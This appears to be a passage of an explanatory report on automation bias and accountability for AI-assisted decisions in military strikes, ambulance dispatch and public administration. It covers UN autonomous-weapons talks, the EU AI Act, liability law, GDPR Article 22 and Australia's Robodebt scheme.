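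That version may not last long. Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the president told the armed forces in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Xinhua report that relays The Washington Post, says a presidential memorandum that month ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. By late September, the government had not published a new version. Congress may also legislate. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved such rules, though committee approval alone does not make them law.

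The United States also promoted the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It calls on states to train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias", as Kahn and colleagues note.

The declaration isn't binding, and training can't give a reviewer more time or a second source.

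### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted elements for a possible agreement.

The agreed text concerns weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last session, the chair recorded that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon still fits the description if people chose a broad class of targets and left it to find them. But software that only proposes targets for a person to approve doesn't fit, so an agreement based on this text might not cover systems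 like Maven or, as the sources describe it, Lavender.

The experts' earlier drafts were more specific. Under the May 2025 draft, states were to take measures against automation bias. According to the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, the July 2026 draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It also set out practical measures for exercising human judgement and control.

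On the last day, American and Russian diplomats spent almost 15 hours revising the text in private, according to The Washington Post's account in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Neither government answered its questions.

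Even with the clause deleted, the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target still applies, so a person must still review the target in some cases. The clause would have made violations easier to prove, because an investigator would only have had to show that no person reviewed the target, not that a review was feasible. But unless the clause also required a meaningful review, an army could have complied by having someone glance at each target.

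The experts' report kept a general requirement of control and human judgement. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the experts' chair called the result "monumental", while Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute. Türkiye had already stated for the record that it understood the words about control to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control, though other states may read them differently. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

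Those negotiations have not begun. In November, the convention's members instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording changed overnight. The proposal still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions at about 2 a.m., but both were gone by 3:30, reportedly because Russia objected.

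JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting or open to negotiating binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, defended the compromise as a significant step forward.

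American and Chinese leaders have also spoken about human control, but so far they have put even less in writing. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026).

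Without a written text, neither government can show that the other has broken its commitment. It's also unclear what "involved" would mean, since the word describes both a person who approves a target after 20 seconds and one who wrote the rules a month earlier.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a fire service and an army use the same image-recognition software, the Act can cover the fire service's use but not the army's.

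Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances or sets their priorities, or triages emergency patients. The AI used in the Copenhagen alert and the Swedish ambulance comparison appears to qualify. A tool that only transcribes calls might be exempt under an exception for narrow procedural tasks. This entry doesn't cover wildfire cameras or flood forecasts, although software that helps run critical infrastructure may fall under another.

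Article 14 deals mainly with providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output and, where appropriate, stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* treats this as an unusual case of a law naming a psychological tendency.

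Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months.

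A regulator can enforce these duties without proving that anyone was hurt. For example, it can act against an ambulance service that gives its dispatchers no training or no authority to override the software. But the Act gives the family of a harmed patient no claim for damages, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

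A provider might also satisfy Article 14's awareness requirement with a notice that does little for patients. Kupfer and colleagues' warning changed where people looked but didn't clearly improve their choices. Neither article sets a minimum time for oversight, but if a proper check takes 40 seconds and the service allows 20, a regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective and that staff lack the necessary support.

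The argument is theoretical for now because the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI do not yet apply. For listed uses such as emergency dispatch, an amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

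### Negligence and defective products

Until then, and in most countries outside the EU, the family of a patient who died because of a dispatch error will rely mainly on the older law of negligence. The family must usually prove that the service owed the patient a duty, that it fell below a reasonable standard of care, and that this caused the harm. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), an English court held that an ambulance service owed a duty to a patient once it had accepted the call. Many American states protect public emergency services from liability unless the fault was gross or deliberate.

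Whether a dispatcher followed the machine or overrode it, a court will ask what a competent dispatcher would have done with the same information in the same time. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, an English hospital case from the 1980s, one of the appeal judges said that courts must make full allowance for the pressures of an emergency. But an employer that creates the pressure through poor staffing can itself be negligent, and it will usually have to pay for its dispatcher's negligence as well.

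AI advice may affect whether jurors hold a doctor liable. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received AI advice on a drug dose and whose patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice were safer from liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care offered no similar protection. This gives doctors another reason to follow AI advice to give standard care, even if they suspect that the patient is an exception.

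Causation is often the hardest thing to prove. Most people whose hearts stop outside hospital die even when help comes quickly. Some legal systems, including England's, require proof that the patient would probably have survived, so a family could show that a dispatcher carelessly ignored a correct alert and still lose the case. Some others compensate for a lost chance of survival.

Suppliers are subject to product liability law. A new EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

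A cardiac-arrest detector is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, which depends partly on its instructions and warnings. An error doesn't necessarily make it defective, since nobody can expect it to be right every time. If it is defective, the company can't reduce what it owes the patient on the grounds that a dispatcher should have caught the mistake, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the ambulance service afterwards. This helps protect the operator from becoming a moral crumple zone.

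### Who may use the system for what

Suppliers and users can also divide responsibility by contract, specifying who tests the system, who trains its users, who pays for mistakes and which uses the supplier forbids. The contract binds only the parties, so a victim can rarely enforce it.

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should set such limits. According to Invezz, a Pentagon strategy of 9 January required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" and to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within six months. The strategy also described moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. Anthropic refused the broader terms, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

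In a public statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. He argued that current models weren't reliable enough to power weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in either use, but wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

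The government and its AI supplier both have reasonable arguments about responsibility. Courts and Congress can hold a government department to account for how it wages war in ways they can't hold a software company, and an army can't easily make plans that depend on a supplier who may refuse. But the supplier may know better than anyone where its model fails, and a contract that permits "any lawful use" leaves the customer to decide what is lawful, often in secret.

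Neither set of terms does much to prevent rushed approvals. A strike that an officer approves after 20 seconds doesn't come from a fully autonomous weapon, so Anthropic's limit wouldn't forbid it, and the Pentagon would consider the strike lawful if it had followed its own procedure. A supplier also can't enforce any limit without knowing how customers use its system, and Amodei could not say whether Claude had played a part at Minab.

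### Twenty seconds under both regimes

Suppose targeting software marks a building as an enemy command post. An officer approves the recommendation in 20 seconds, and the strike kills 12 people in what turns out to be a clinic. With one click, the officer could have opened a recent photograph showing ambulances outside. Studying it would have taken a minute, and the building could not have moved in that time. But the commander expected 180 decisions an hour, or one every 20 seconds.

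Two patients in a European city are waiting for one ambulance. The software recommends sending it to the first, the dispatcher agrees after 20 seconds, and the second patient dies. A nurse had noted that the second patient's lips were turning blue. Reading the note would have taken another 15 seconds, but the service had told dispatchers to choose within 20.

| | Strike on the clinic | Ambulance sent to the wrong patient |
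|---|---|---|
| Person who approved | Probably no war crime, because the mistake was honest. Dereliction is possible, but the officer kept to the ordered pace | Negligent if a competent dispatcher would have read the note despite the rule |
| Commander or ambulance service | Criminally liable only with proof of intent, knowledge or perhaps recklessness | Liable for the dispatcher's negligence, and for its own if the 20-second rule was unreasonable |
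| Supplier | Probably safe from the families in an American court | Liable if the software was defective and this caused the death |
| State | Probably responsible, because a one-minute check was feasible | Liable if it runs the service, under the ordinary rules |

If earlier reviews had shown that officers making 180 decisions an hour kept approving clinics as targets, the commander's choice to continue at that pace would look more like recklessness than a mistake. The ambulance service, too, could no longer call the death unforeseeable if there had been earlier incidents.

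The ambulance service may have a defence that the commander lacks. If other callers were waiting, spending 15 more seconds on this choice might have delayed help for someone else, and a court would have to decide whether the limit was a sensible compromise. The family would also have to prove that the second patient would probably have lived if the ambulance had come. From December 2027, a regulator could ask, without proving any of this, whether the 20-second rule allowed effective oversight.

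Now suppose the officer really had only 20 seconds. The software identifies a vehicle speeding towards a checkpoint as a car bomb, and the officer has no other source. If the officer acts on this and the car turns out to have carried a family, the officer probably broke no rule, and neither did the state if it had properly tested the software, trained its users and set up the checkpoint with enough warning and distance. Similarly, the dispatcher would not be negligent if the nurse's note had arrived after the ambulance left.

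The patient's relatives would also have a much better chance than the clinic's families of finding out which version was true. They could ask a court to order the service and the supplier to hand over their logs. The clinic's families would usually depend on an investigation by the army that carried out the strike, and the army could classify the result.

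## How do these settings differ from public administration?

Public administration is the work of applying general rules to individual cases, such as benefits claims, permits and tax returns. Someone whose benefits claim fails usually gets a letter that gives the reasons and explains how to appeal, whereas a patient's family may have to go to court to see an ambulance service's logs. Lawyers have spent decades working out how officials should answer for administrative decisions, but evidence on how officials use machine advice is newer. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) notes that until recently, studies of automation bias came from other fields, starting with aviation.

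The table compares typical arrangements for three decisions. Details vary between countries.

| | Benefits decision | Ambulance dispatch | Strike approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time budget | Days or weeks, though perhaps only minutes of an official's attention | Seconds to minutes | Seconds or minutes for a moving target, days or weeks for a planned one |
| Reversibility | The office can repay money but can't undo an eviction | The dispatcher can redirect a vehicle but can't recover lost minutes | None after impact |
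| Duty to give reasons | To the claimant, usually in writing | Rarely to the caller, sometimes to a family or court later | Mostly to superiors |
| Right of appeal | To a tribunal or court | None in time to matter, only a complaint or lawsuit afterwards | None for the people hit |
| Record kept | Case file and decision letter | Call recording and timed log | Logs, messages and video, often secret |
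| Training of the decider | Benefit rules and office procedure | Call protocols and supervised practice | Weapons, procedures and the law of war |
| Who reviews afterwards | Supervisors, tribunals, ombudsmen and auditors | The service's own medical staff, sometimes a regulator or court | Usually the armed force itself |

Time and training determine whether people can check advice and would recognise a mistake, so they affect behaviour most directly. Appeals and outside reviews mainly affect accountability, because they let someone demand an explanation. A tribunal that meets six months later can't help a dispatcher who has 20 seconds to choose a patient.

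In public administration, the duty to give reasons can improve the decision being made. An official who has to write down why a claimant isn't entitled to a benefit must look for a reason in the file, and may discover that there isn't one. Software that also drafts the letter removes much of this effect. Dispatchers and officers explain their decisions afterwards, if at all, so the duty can only improve their later decisions.

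Whether a decision can be reversed may also affect how people behave. Officials who expect a tribunal to correct their mistakes may check less, whereas the Israeli soldiers who assessed simulated strikes became warier of AI as the possible harm to civilians grew.

The settings also differ in how organisations learn about their mistakes. An ambulance crew soon meets the patient, so the service can find out whether the dispatcher was right. A benefits office relies more on appeals. Suppose it refuses 2,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly, and one in ten of the people it wrongly refused appeals and wins. The office then learns of 30 mistakes, or 1.5% of its refusals, when the true rate is 15%. Appeals don't reveal any of the claims it wrongly paid, because the people who received the money have no reason to appeal. An army that waits for complaints may learn even less, because the people it killed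 by mistake can't make them.

### How officials use advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. In the first experiment, 605 people showed no greater tendency to follow the algorithm than the expert.

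The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result but revealed a different problem, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether it came from an algorithm or a person, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and again found no automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefits fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so they couldn't tell whether it had changed anyone's behaviour. Civil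 servants may simply differ from the public, or the result of the second experiment may have been chance.

Like the Israeli experiments, these compared two sources of advice, so they don't show whether people rejected enough bad advice.

Police officers seem to be selective in a similar way. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (*‘Just like I thought’*) asked 124 Dutch officers where they would go to intercept offenders fleeing a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system recommended one of two locations. The researchers knew from interviews with police which location would match officers' intuition. For instance, officers expect offenders to head for the motorway in a fast car after a cash-machine robbery. Across 294 completed scenarios, trust in the recommendation averaged about 5.3 on a seven-point scale when it matched that intuition and 4.9 when it did not. Explaining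 the recommendation made no significant difference.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought. But officers also rated their trust in the other recommendations above the scale's midpoint of 4. In the researchers' model, each additional point of trust multiplied the odds of following a recommendation by about 1.28, so the 0.38-point difference in trust between the two kinds of recommendation would raise the odds by only about 10%. The scenarios had no known right answer, so we can't tell whether officers who rejected the advice were right to do so.

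Having people check an AI's advice may not prevent discrimination if they follow that advice selectively. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of job or loan applicants. Given the participants' professions, the results may not apply to civil servants. About a third had no AI, a third had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers had warned the last group that relying on its system could lead them to discriminate.

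Participants followed the two systems equally often. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, which a warning about discrimination doesn't provide.

Evidence from officials at work is more encouraging. Snow interviewed officials for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that they most often combined an algorithm's output with their own judgement, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. But people who defer without noticing wouldn't mention it in an interview. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial. Child-protection workers with access to an algorithm didn't follow it mechanically, and hospital admissions for child injuries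 fell by 21%.

### Is a decision automated or human?

European data-protection law gives people special rights when a machine decides about them without a person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as it stood in 2023, applies when three conditions are met:

1. Someone or something has made a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, such as software that uses personal data to predict the person's behaviour.
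3. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The law forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an exception applies, the person must still have safeguards, including the right to give their side, to contest the decision and to ask for a human to intervene.

In *Automation bias in public administration*, Ruschemeier and Hondrich argue that this division between "fully automated" and "human" decisions is untenable. The law relies on human decisions to ensure fairness and quality, but they think people prone to automation bias can't reliably ensure either. An official who approves whatever the software suggests adds no human judgement, yet the approval can take the decision outside Article 22.

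In *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector*, Ruschemeier (2023) criticised the law for covering only fully automated decisions and warned that the risk of automation bias grows when people routinely make many similar decisions, as benefits officials do. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) adds that officials may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility.

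Software can also affect a decision without recommending an outcome. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes systems that sort cases into streams, which determines what kind of human judgement each case receives. If software puts a claim in the stream for routine refusals, an official may still decide it but give it only two minutes. Emergency call software has a similar effect when it sets the order in which dispatchers consider patients.

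A German credit case extended the rule to some systems that only advise. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but wouldn't disclose the details of how it was calculated, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the score largely determines whether the person gets the loan.

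The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. It also worried that people would otherwise be unable to get an explanation, because the agency would have no duty to explain the score and the bank usually wouldn't know how the agency had calculated it.

The University of Hagen's *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem*, which describes Ruschemeier and Hondrich's project, states that Article 22 doesn't cover decision-support systems. Since the ruling, that statement is too broad, because Article 22 can cover a system whose output nearly always determines the decision. It still doesn't cover systems with weaker influence, even if they sometimes lead an official to make a bad decision.

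It may also be hard to prove that a system falls under the ruling. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it, and the court set no percentage threshold. The Swedish dispatchers followed their software's recommendation about 81% of the time, which probably isn't "almost all cases". A higher figure wouldn't prove rubber-stamping, since careful reviewers would usually agree with accurate software. The legal test therefore depends on how much the output determines the result, which is a separate question from whether anyone checked it.

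Article 22 of the GDPR is badly suited to emergencies. The preamble's examples are online credit applications and recruitment, and none of the article's exceptions is for saving lives. In the flood example, the centre sends boats by a pre-agreed rule when coordinators have no time to check. If this counts as a decision with a significant effect on the caller, a European rescue service would probably need a law that authorises it, because someone on a roof has no contract with the service and may be unable to give explicit consent. The right to human intervention would also come too late for that person, although the family could use a later review to find out what went wrong. The GDPR doesn't cover national defence, so the people an army targets have no rights under it.

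### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme to recover welfare payments shows that having plenty of time doesn't guarantee a proper check. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that it looked for overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. Some of the supposed debts were years old, so another week of checking would have done little harm.

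The scheme relied heavily on averaging a person's income over a period, often a whole year, even though benefits depended on what the person earned each fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the inquiry, explains in Austaxpolicy that this effectively assumed stable earnings. The assumption was especially poor for people without standard full-time work and for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

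Suppose a student earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights and then has no income for the other 13. Under simplified, invented benefit rules, the student correctly receives A$600 in each fortnight without income. That benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 in a fortnight.

1. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 each.
2. With an income of A$1,000, the benefit should have been 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200.
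3. The office therefore concludes that it paid A$400 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and demands A$5,200.

The student owes nothing, and checking payslips would have revealed the error without any knowledge of machine learning. Before Robodebt, staff normally looked for such evidence themselves. Under the scheme, the department largely left people to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Meanwhile, its reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

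In many cases, no official could check the calculation, because the department had designed the process that way. This differs from the automation bias of a pilot who follows a faulty checklist. Ministers had put the scheme forward as a budget measure, so catching errors would have reduced the savings they had promised. In the preface to the inquiry's report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes remarked on how little interest there had been in the scheme's legality and how rushed its introduction was.

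Many people appealed their Robodebt debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that several oversight bodies investigated the scheme and numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, yet it continued until 2019. The department didn't appeal those decisions, and the tribunal didn't publish its first-level rulings. A ruling could therefore help one claimant while the department used the same method on everyone else.

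The mistakes were also not fully reversible. The government later refunded money and settled a class action, but according to Community Legal Centres Australia, the inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### Deadlines that someone chose

Robodebt was introduced in a rush, although the old debts could have waited. Ordinary office work can also leave little time for each decision. An official who has to decide 60 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day gets 7.5 minutes for each, and may have less time than an intelligence analyst who spends weeks examining a fixed building before a strike. The police officers whom Selten and colleagues tested also belong to public administration, where researchers call them "street-level bureaucrats", and they have only minutes to intercept a robber.

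The more useful distinction is between deadlines set by the event, like the Tornado crew's one minute, and deadlines set by the organisation. In a benefits office, managers usually set the deadline by deciding how many files each official must finish, so they can relax it by hiring more people or accepting fewer cases.

The organisation also decides what it rewards. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* suggests that many experiments found automation bias because participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. Officials may be in the same position if their managers count finished files but not mistakes. A longer deadline wouldn't help them much, because they would still gain nothing by spending the extra time on review.

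Benefits claimants can't always wait either, since a delayed payment may mean missed rent. But an office can often pay provisionally and check later. Robodebt did the reverse, in effect treating a debt as real until the person disproved it. An army can't undo firing if a later check finds a mistake.

### What urgent services can borrow

Urgent services can adopt some safeguards from public administration without slowing anyone down. An operator who has 20 seconds can't write reasons, but the system can save what was on the screen, what other evidence was available and when the operator responded. This record is probably more reliable than reasons written the next day, when the operator knows the outcome and may remember the decision as more careful than it was.

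Later review also transfers, but urgent services shouldn't rely on complaints. They can review a random sample of decisions, including those that seemed to go well. If a share *e* of all decisions is wrong, a sample of *n* has roughly this chance of containing at least one mistake:

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing every mistake. A sample of about 300 reduces that chance to 5%. The reviewers also need evidence that the original operator didn't have, such as a hospital diagnosis or an independent investigation of the strike, or they may repeat the operator's error.

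An armed force could let security-cleared outsiders do this work without making the files public. The outsiders would need the power to suspend a faulty procedure, or they could keep finding the same mistake for years. The tribunals in the Robodebt cases either lacked that power or did not use it.

Compensation can also be used in public administration, and it doesn't require finding someone to blame first. The United States paid the families of Flight 655's passengers without admitting liability. An ambulance service could likewise pay for harm caused by a reasonable automatic rule, even if no dispatcher or manager had done wrong. Payment would help the family where there is a responsibility gap, although it wouldn't give them an explanation. If payments are cheap, an organisation may prefer them to fixing the system.

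Public administration can hold a hearing before a decision, but the most urgent cases leave no time for one. A dispatcher can't hear arguments from two patients who need the same ambulance, and an appeal can't suspend a strike that has already happened. Organisations can sometimes consult people earlier, when writing the rules. Seattle, for example, could have asked residents about AI on medical calls before introducing it.

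Armed forces can also gather information from civilians in advance. The law of war requires them to give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Hospitals can also send their coordinates to the forces fighting nearby. Médecins Sans Frontières had sent the coordinates of its Kunduz hospital days before an American gunship attacked it, but the crew didn't know they were firing at the hospital.
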